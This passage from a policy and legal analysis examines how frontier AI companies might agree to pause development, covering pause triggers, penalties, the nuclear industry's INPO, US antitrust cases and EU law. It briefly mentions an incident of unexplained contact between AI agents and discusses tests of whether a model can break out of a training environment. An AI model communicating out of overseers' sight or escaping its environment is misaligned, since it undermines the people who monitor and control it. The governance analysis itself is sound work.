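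Cloud suppliers could be useful members too. Alaga and Schuett suggest that these suppliers change their terms of service to restrict computing power during a pause. But some also develop frontier models, so one member could control a competitor's chips.

The list of activities may matter more than the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

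| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model can do AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |

The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the periods apply throughout the takeoff. All the figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Even so, they suggest that an agreement to stop only large training runs would achieve little. An agreement should also cover reinforcement learning, research into better algorithms, and the use of new models for either.

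Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A cap seems better for a slowdown lasting years, because nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous. But on the day of a failed test, staff can follow a list of forbidden activities more easily than a cap.

### The trigger and the notice

A failed test, a measure such as log-perplexity crossing a limit, or a serious incident could trigger a pause. Incidents should count because they can reveal dangers nobody thought to test for. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which is close to the third step of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

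When one company's failed test pauses every company, each company faces more false alarms. Four companies that each tested six models a year would run 24 tests. If a test wrongly failed a safe model 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 percent. Requiring the model to fail a second, independent test as well would reduce that to 6 percent. But if each test caught 90 percent of dangerous models, only 81 percent of them would fail both. Companies could stop for a week after the first failure, and for longer only if the model also failed the second test.

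A second test by an outsider would also make the trigger harder to abuse. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company might start a pause dishonestly, either to hold back its competitors if it is leading or to catch up if it has fallen behind. For this reason, a company's own tests should not be enough to stop its rivals.

The finder can notify the others directly, publish the finding, or go through a third party such as the auditor. A third party is the best choice for most findings, because it can leave out trade secrets and because publishing might help attackers. The notice should give the test, the score, and the model's approximate size, and say whether anyone had been using the model. It should not explain how the company trained the model, because that would help rivals copy it.

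The effect of a 24-hour reporting deadline depends on when the 24 hours start. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after discovering it, so a deadline counted from the discovery would have sped up the disclosure by hours at most. If companies had a duty to report unexplained contact between agents, OpenAI could have warned other developers weeks earlier, because its staff had noticed such contact in late May.

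Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises companies to plan how to handle trade secrets and who will bear liability. A written warning could become evidence against a member that ignored it. This risk would encourage companies to comply once they had signed, but it could also make their lawyers reluctant to let them sign.

### Length, restart and safety work

A pause of fixed length is easy to promise and to explain to investors, but a company could wait it out. A pause that ends only when the companies meet a condition gives them a reason to solve the problem, though it could last for years if the condition is too hard. A sensible compromise is a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, that renews unless the auditor confirms the companies have met the condition.

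The condition has to be specific. OpenAI's chief scientist also asked for a specific condition when he proposed a limit on perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to his proposal. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei's September essay named four uses for the extra time: better operations, alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. An agreement could turn some of these into requirements. For better operations, it might require that outsiders attack the training environment for two weeks and fail to get out. A pass mark for interpretability would be much harder to set with today's methods.

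Almost everyone wants to exempt safety research, but some of it makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. They propose restricting the data and computing power for safety research during a pause, and capping the capability gains it may produce. A cap is harder to evade than a list of permitted projects, provided an evaluator tests the models before and after the research.

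### Penalties and withdrawal

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the chance of discovery. If training through a pause were worth $2 billion and rivals had a 40 percent chance of finding out, the fine would have to be more than $5 billion. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the fine to revenue. US courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the harm, so the companies would have to explain in the contract why a breach would do so much damage. They could also deposit the money with a third party in advance, so they wouldn't have to collect it from a rival after a breach.

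The other obvious penalty is for everyone else to resume work. This takes no effort to arrange, and in the models discussed earlier, the threat of it gives rivals a reason to comply. But if the danger is real, resuming work endangers the public as well as punishing the cheat, so it should come after the fine, once the cheat has had a short time to stop.

If companies could leave the agreement at any moment, one could leave as soon as its own model failed. Arms control treaties often require notice before withdrawal, and the United States gave the required six months before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Six months is a long time in AI, so companies would probably insist on less. They could agree that nobody may leave during the first 90 days of a pause unless a developer outside the agreement overtakes them. Few boards would sign without that exception, because of their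 duties to shareholders.

Whether any of these clauses binds the companies also depends on its wording. The White House Accord of September states that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments explains that nobody can show a company has broken a sentence worded this way, so government lawyers would strike out both words and write "will" or "shall" instead.

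### "We will if they will"

A conditional public commitment is a simpler alternative to a contract. Each company announces that it will slow down if certain others do. A company can make such an announcement in an afternoon. In its June essay on recursive self-improvement, which Lawfare quotes, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided its rivals near the frontier did the same and others could verify it. This is more than most companies have offered.

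But the sentence leaves a lot undecided, and the word "expect" makes it a forecast rather than a promise. A company that did not want to slow down could argue that a Chinese developer was near the frontier and had not stopped, or that nobody could properly verify what its rivals were doing. In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He was rejecting a general halt, but a competitor could reasonably wonder whether the June offer still stood.

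Even precise conditions fail if each company waits for another. Suppose five companies each promise to slow down if enough of the others do. The first requires at least one other company to slow, the second two, the third three, and the last two all four. If all five slowed together, every condition would be met. But if each waits until enough others have slowed, all five will keep racing without breaking their promises, because each needs at least one other company to go first.

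A third party could solve this by collecting the pledges and announcing a common start date once they were compatible. But the arrangement would still be fragile. If one of the two companies that required four others also required a Chinese developer to join, and none did, it would stay out. The other would then have only three others and drop out, followed by the company that required three, and so on until all five had left. A contract that takes effect with four signatures avoids this, because every company that signs has accepted the same minimum.

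After Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan in September, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases broke no promise, because Hassabis had not set any conditions under which Google would slow down.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to companies' researchers, who would pledge to stop work under agreed conditions and accept the personal risk. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI shows how much power researchers have when they act together. But those staff had jobs waiting at Microsoft and shares to protect, whereas researchers who keep this pledge could lose their jobs and shares.

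### A case with four companies

Suppose four companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, have signed an agreement with a shared auditor. No member may continue training a model that can break into a simulated, well-defended network in more than 10 percent of attempts. On day 1 the auditor tests a half-trained Alder model, which succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts. Alder stops the run, and the auditor notifies the others on day 2. Birch, which is training a larger model of the same kind, stops too.

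Cedar disputes the result, and it has a fair point. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 65 percent, so it might be within the limit. The disputes clause determines what happens next. If members may keep training until an arbitrator rules, Cedar could gain a month on Birch. Birch would probably restart too, and the pause would end before anyone had investigated the model. If members must stop before arguing their case, Cedar loses only the time a second test takes. By day 9 the auditor has made 50 new attempts, of which 16 succeed. The plausible range is now about 20 to 47 percent, well above the limit, so Cedar's objection no longer holds.

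Dogwood had planned to release a smaller model on day 6. Whether it can depends on what the agreement means by "similar".

- **Similar computing power.** Dogwood used a quarter as much as Alder, so the release goes ahead with no further check.
- **A similar training method.** Dogwood used the same method, so it has to wait for Alder's investigation, which could take months.
- **A similar test result.** The auditor runs the same test 50 times on Dogwood's model, which never succeeds. Its true success rate is probably below about 7 percent, so Dogwood releases it three days late.

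The test result is the best definition because it measures the danger itself, but it works only if the auditor has enough staff to test several companies' models at once. Dogwood will also resist the delay more if it has promised customers a date. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that developers should avoid such promises and plan other uses for idle computers.

The restart clause determines how much time each company loses after a test finds a problem. Birch adds safeguards and passes a stricter test on day 30, but Alder doesn't pass until day 65. If each company may resume when it passes, Alder loses 35 days to Birch, partly because the auditor happened to test Alder first. Companies would learn to delay testing or make it less thorough. If everyone has to wait for Alder, Birch remains paused for 35 days after solving the problem. A rule that nobody resumes before day 45 would cut Alder's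 disadvantage to 20 days. The auditor could reduce it further by telling Alder what Birch had learned about the repair, provided Birch agreed.

In this case, the outcome depends on the rules for disputes, similar models and restarting, not on the size of the fine. These rules are much easier to negotiate before anyone knows whose model will fail.

### The Frontier Model Forum and other channels

The companies already have an organisation that could pass on such notices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That covers much of what a notice would contain. The Forum could also agree on common definitions and testing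 methods.

Alaga and Schuett wanted to go further and require Forum members to commit to pausing. Each company would have its own agreement with the Forum, notify it of failed tests, and stop work when the Forum reported that another company had failed one. There is no public sign that the Forum has adopted such a rule. The Forum would also be a weak enforcer, because the companies it would have to discipline fund and run it. Its most severe penalty would be expulsion, which would free a company from its duties when the others most needed it to keep them.

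Membership is another difficulty. SpaceXAI was not in the Forum when the members signed their information-sharing agreement, but it signed the White House Accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the world's cloud computing, did not. Under the Accord, the signatories "will meet regularly" to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that these meetings could be the most important part of the Accord, if they let the companies talk without breaching competition law. The companies could use these meetings to negotiate an agreement, but they are a poor way to send an urgent warning, which needs someone on duty at night.

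Public posts reach everyone at once, but they are probably the worst way to negotiate. Subscribers have already sued four of the companies over the replies to Amodei's September essay (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

### The nuclear industry's example

The US nuclear industry set up a standing safety body within a year of its worst accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That October a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

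INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what good work looks like and take ideas home. The team watches operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The grades are not public, but chief executives learn how everyone did when they meet each year. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed much of INPO's influence to this peer pressure.

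Operators also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers. The contribution can now exceed $100 million per reactor, so each owner has a direct interest in how carefully the others work.

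Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its rules over the same period. INPO also struggled when a company ignored it, and its peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made serious changes only after the regulator shut the plant in 1987, when operators were found to have been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and its two top executives left in early 1988.

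The companies that founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost nothing by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn things worth billions. Safer reactors also tend to run for more of the year and earn more, whereas an AI company that slows its development gives up income. INPO also inspects a technology that changes slowly, and if it visited an AI company every two years, it would miss several generations of models.

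AI companies could copy the inspections and the confidential grades fairly quickly, using independent evaluators instead of competitors' staff. The financial pressure would be harder to reproduce. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident might be uninsurable, in which case insurers could not use higher premiums to push companies toward safety. The companies could agree to pay for one another's accidents, which would give each a strong reason to care when a rival's model failed a test. It would probably take a law to make them do this, as it did for the reactor owners.

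## Keeping the agreement within competition law

Competitors generally may not agree to compete less, even for a good cause. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and a pact to develop AI more slowly could well break it. The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a company that stopped training under such a pact could not collect the agreed fine from a rival that carried on.

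### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to companies that act together. A company may delay its next model on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. But an agreement need not be written or even spoken. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and judges can infer one from what companies say and do.

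A court can find a conspiracy based on an open invitation if the recipients act on it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight named at the top. He asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew that the plan needed the others and joined in. Amodei's September essay was also an open invitation, and its recipients could read each other's replies. But the distributors acted on the letter by changing their film rental terms, and a company that posts "Dario is right" hasn't acted on the essay until it slows something down.

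Courts are more forgiving when a company had its own reasons for what it did. In October 2008, the head of AirTran told investors that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow Delta. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. Passengers sued, and in 2017 an appeals court ruled for the airlines because Delta had independent reasons for the fee. An AI company that delays a model would be in a similar position if its records showed that it had decided alone, on its own evidence.

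An offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can still act against it. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell his only rival how they could end a price war. This makes conditional pledges legally risky. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if its rivals did, which was probably too vague to count as such an offer. A pledge that named the rivals and the date would be more useful for slowing development together, but it would also carry more legal risk.

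### Why a slowdown looks like a restriction of output

Judges use two main tests under Section 1. They treat some agreements between rivals, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a market. The companies can then show that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have gained the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Plaintiffs rarely win under this test, so Holland & Knight regard the choice of test as decisive for pacing agreements.

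A joint pause resembles a restriction of output because customers would get fewer or weaker new models than they would under competition. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called limits on price and output the "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but concedes that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output.

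The NCAA case also offers the companies' best argument for the gentler test, the rule of reason. The Court applied it to limits on how many college football games could be televised, because teams have to cooperate on some things to have a league at all, though it still struck the limits down. AI companies could similarly argue that a pause is a necessary part of a real joint safety programme. Their argument is weaker because each frontier developer already builds models without the others' help, while a football team needs opponents. It would be stronger if the companies actually ran tests together and paused only work that failed those tests.

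Companies that agree to slow an improvement can break competition law even if they keep selling just as much. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big US carmakers over their joint research on pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the programme as a way to get cleaner exhausts sooner, but the department alleged that they had used it to delay the devices. The carmakers settled that year without a trial and accepted a ban on such agreements. No court ruled on the facts, so the case is a weak precedent. But it shows that the government has treated an agreed slowdown in innovation as a competition offence, and that companies can be accused of using a programme they justify by the public good for the opposite purpose.

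### Whether safety can justify it

The closest ruling on safety went against the companies' argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

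This is very close to the companies' reason for pacing. They want to slow down together because they think the race is dangerous, which amounts to saying that competition is harmful. One of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that the ruling arguably prevents judges and officials from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition at all. The same expert feared that if safety counted, every other social goal would soon count too.

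A good cause also failed to protect the lawyers in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). They defended poor people in Washington and refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which they said would improve the defence their clients received. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. An appeals court was more sympathetic in *United States v. Brown University* (1993), where a group of leading universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement let more poor students attend, and the case then settled.

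The Brown decision suggests that companies should put their case in terms of what customers gain. They could argue that buyers cannot judge whether a model is safe, and that common tests let companies compete on safety as well as on capability. That would be a good argument for common tests and for publishing the results, but a much weaker one for a clause that forbids a company to train a better model. None of these cases involved a risk of mass deaths, and a judge with strong evidence of such a risk might well look for a way to allow a short pause, though a board could not safely plan on that.

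### The subscribers' lawsuit

The first test of these rules for AI companies may be *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a class action that four consumers filed in federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which would reduce the value of subscriptions. They ask for triple damages, an order against the agreement and a jury trial.

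The complaint relies almost entirely on what the companies said in public, as Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains. It treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the rival executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites three other statements:

- The July staff statement on pacing mentioned competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.
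- After Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a waiver from the government, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs take the request as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark as a sign that they meant to go ahead anyway.
- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

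The plaintiffs object that rivals made the decision to slow down for each other. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and Huamani reports that they have no objection to a company slowing down by itself, to companies asking the government for regulation, or to a request for an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the claim that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the rule from the engineers' case.

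Companies can publicly call for slower development without agreeing to slow down by a given amount. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and the replies to Amodei set no date, limit or length. The companies' later behaviour also gives the plaintiffs little support, since Anthropic and Google both kept releasing new models. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes private contact, but he was talking about safety work. The Constitution protects joint requests to the government, including most of what the July signatories asked for.

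The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. In an invented example, 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 10 percent less to them for six months. They would lose $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million, and any one of the four companies could have to pay all of it. Business customers might claim far more, but $360 million is less than two days' worth of the payments that Anthropic owes over the next year. The companies may worry more about having to hand over internal messages in which staff discuss how dangerous their models are.

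The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November, lists the suit as new and mentions no ruling. There was no public sign of one by early December. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit makes later delays riskier. If Google had announced a six-week delay the day after Anthropic announced its own in November, the plaintiffs could have cited it as evidence that the companies were carrying out the agreement. The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend would help a company show that it had decided on a delay independently.

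### Six kinds of cooperation by legal risk

The table ranks what companies might do from safest to most dangerous. The ratings are a judgement based on the cases above and assume that the companies have no special protection.

| What the companies do | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide separately to slow down | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Share safety research | Low | It can improve products without limiting them |
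| Set common safety standards | Low to moderate | The standards may shut out competitors |
| Tell each other release dates | High | Rivals can match each other's timing |
| Agree on a joint limit | High | It restricts how good a product may become |
| Agree on a joint pause | Very high | It stops competing work outright |

Separate decisions to slow development create legal risk only when they look coordinated. To avoid this, a company could announce a delay and its reasons to its customers and investors without saying what other companies should do.

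**Safety research** includes joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared alignment methods, and pooled computers for safety work, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Companies that share warnings about attacks and software flaws can point to a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. A notice that a model has escaped its test environment would be similar, provided it left out the model's launch date.

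**Common standards** are lawful if the process is open and companies remain free to ignore the result. But established firms have used safety standards to keep out newcomers. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits to vote down approval of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust law. A standard that required, say, a billion-dollar security programme for every model would raise the same suspicion that established firms were trying to exclude competitors.

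**Release dates** are sensitive because companies that know each other's launch plans can compete less hard without agreeing to do so. Judges usually assess an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but they may also treat it as evidence of a secret agreement. This is a problem for companies that pause together, because a restart date is the kind of plan that competition lawyers tell rivals not to discuss.

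**A joint limit**, such as OpenAI's proposed ceiling on pretraining progress, would be somewhat easier to defend under competition law than a pause, because companies could still compete below it. However, they would have agreed not to offer customers anything better than the limit allows.

A joint pause is hardest to defend if it has no end date or covers work that has passed its tests. Of the four versions Alaga and Schuett describe, public pressure carries the least legal risk and a contract between rivals carries the most. In the version where the law requires a pause, the companies don't need to agree on one.

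The companies could reduce the legal risk by agreeing on the test but not on the response. They would all use the same auditor, who would publish any failure, and each company would then decide alone whether to stop. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction between an agreement to slow down and an agreement to invest in safety research while "independently determining our development timelines".

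Such an arrangement would provide much of the information that companies need, but a company could ignore a failed test without breaking a commitment. Passing messages through the auditor would not make a secret agreement legal, as the distributors in *Interstate Circuit* found. The clauses that make a slowdown reliable generally also make it look more like a cartel. A fine for violating the agreement, a notice period before leaving, and a common restart date are all evidence that the companies gave up their freedom to compete.

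### Ways to get protection

Companies that want a binding limit or pause would need legal protection, and the existing ways to get it were all designed for other purposes.

| Route | What it could cover | Who must act | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | The companies, by filing a notice | Weeks |
| Business review letter | One described plan | The Justice Department | Usually months |
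| Standards body | Common tests and definitions | The body and its members | Often years |
| Government direction | An agreement that officials sponsor and supervise | The president and the Justice Department | About five months in 2020 |
| New exemption | Whatever Congress writes | Congress and the president | Months to years |

#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

This law dates from 1984 and is the quickest to use. It requires judges to assess a qualifying joint research project under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who wins a suit over the notified work can recover only their actual loss, not three times that amount. In the example above, that would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million.

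The law would not apply to that example because it excludes agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that stop a member from doing other research, which is most of what a pause does. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. This would be a fairly small change to a familiar law, and it would cover a pause after a failed test much better than a permanent cap on computing power.

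#### A business review letter

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The Justice Department can answer within days, as it did in 2020 for companies that wanted to distribute medical supplies together. Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said in September that anybody from a frontier developer who brought a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

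A favourable letter would tell the companies only what the department currently intends. Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, though a judge might find the department's reasoning persuasive. The department could also change its mind, and its leadership has been unstable. The head of the division left in February, an acting head spoke for it in the spring, Trump nominated a permanent head in July, and Woodward was in charge by September. A letter suits a defined plan, such as a shared auditor with a fixed set of tests. The department would find it much harder to approve an open-ended promise to go slower.

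#### A standards body

A 2004 law gives standards organisations protection similar to that for joint research projects. An organisation qualifies only if it is open, balances different interests, allows appeals and works by consensus. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. The Frontier Model Forum would probably have to admit customers, smaller developers and critics before it could qualify. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards body could deal with safety concerns under the law as it stands. Such a body could certainly define a test, but a rule against training any model that fails the test would be harder to call a standard.

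#### Government direction

Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices said that federal employees had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court replied that this would not have made the scheme legal. The White House Accord is voluntary, so meetings under it would probably get no immunity either.

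If a law orders every developer to stop at a given point, companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence requires it, and gives those who follow an approved plan a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic, and its agreement took effect in August 2020, about five months after the national emergency began. Officials supervise what companies do under such an agreement, which should reassure people who fear a cartel. However, the president would have to want a slowdown to use the Act this way, and Trump has said he does not.

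#### A new exemption

Only Congress can create an exemption that also stops private suits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did this for companies that share information about cyber threats. Congress can act quickly when its members agree. After a judge ruled against the National Football League's joint television contract in July 1961, Congress legalized such contracts by the end of September. AI companies have less support. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

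#### What the companies have asked for

The companies have asked for protection, but there is no public sign that any of them has received it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that Amodei described in his essay. No company has announced a request for a business review letter, but one could be pending, since the Justice Department publishes requests only when it answers them.

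Companies also lack general guidance. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened a joint public inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace them. Comments closed in May, and the agencies had not published a replacement when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* came out. In March the Justice Department's then acting antitrust chief said it wanted to give businesses clearer guidance on collaborations (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). In September the department was reportedly considering an update on AI safety.

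Bringing back the old guidance would do little to protect an agreement to slow down. Its safe harbour for research required at least three comparable independent research efforts outside the collaboration. Because there are only five leading US developers, no more than two could have joined. The safe harbour also never covered agreements that were illegal per se. New guidance would need a separate passage on safety pauses.

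### Who thinks a waiver is necessary

Many competition lawyers think the companies have exaggerated how much competition law restricts them. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

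They are right about testing, incident reports and security. The disagreement is sharper over the pace of development. Mondaq warns that the 2014 statement on cyber threats may not settle whether companies can legally coordinate development speed or release timing. Kanter also said AI firms do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. That may be true of a single product, but it does not address the companies' worry that a developer that slows down alone will lose to one that does not.

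Anthropic's Amodei has publicly asked for an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's Lehane has said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't need one to talk about safety. Both can be right, because rivals can legally discuss safety in most cases but usually can't agree on a common limit. If its rivals accepted the common limit that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November, OpenAI would find it much harder to do without legal protection.

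Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is among the critics who suspect a cartel. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. He did not name Anthropic, and said he was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation, since he opposed the withdrawal of the old guidelines, saying this left "millions of businesses in the dark".

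Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said existing law could already deal with dangerous or untested products. AI Central adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Its example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners exclusive access to a model for finding security flaws.

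This objection is strong because a joint slowdown would benefit the companies financially. Each could spend less on training and keep earning from its old models, since customers would have no newer ones to switch to. Protecting customers' ability to switch is the main purpose of competition law. A sincere safety pact and a cartel could therefore look the same from outside for a long time.

The terms of an exemption could help distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. The exemption could cover only work on more capable models and leave prices, customers and wages under ordinary law. It could also require the agreement to bind the leaders while letting smaller developers catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. Congress could require the companies to publish the agreement, let an agency end it, and make it expire after a year or two. Companies that want a slowdown for safety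 should find these terms easy to accept. If they insisted on a broad exemption with no end date, Ferguson's suspicion would seem much more justified.

### European law

A US waiver would have no effect in the European Union, where all the companies have customers. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment," which describes a slowdown more directly than anything in the Sherman Act. EU regulators can also act without proving a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior EU official said this in March about pricing software, for which a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better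 than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

EU law makes an exception for agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A 2023 regulation applies this exception to joint research. Felstead quotes the EU as saying that such research can bring better products to consumers sooner. A joint safety laboratory might count as joint research, but an agreement to release models later would have to rely on the general exception, and the companies would have to prove that it met the conditions. They could first ask the Commission for informal guidance, as drug makers did over medicine shortages in 2020.

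## Bringing in governments and developers outside the agreement

AI companies would need more from governments than permission under competition law before they could slow down together. A contract between the companies cannot restrain a developer that doesn't sign it. The signatories can fine one another, but they cannot order a data centre to shut down, negotiate with China about Chinese developers, or control which chips those developers can buy.

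### The White House Accord

The US government's main step so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to AI Central, it says that each company should:

- monitor what its models can do, during training and after deployment
- give an internal team the authority to verify its controls
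- submit to an independent external auditor
- appoint a board committee to oversee the process

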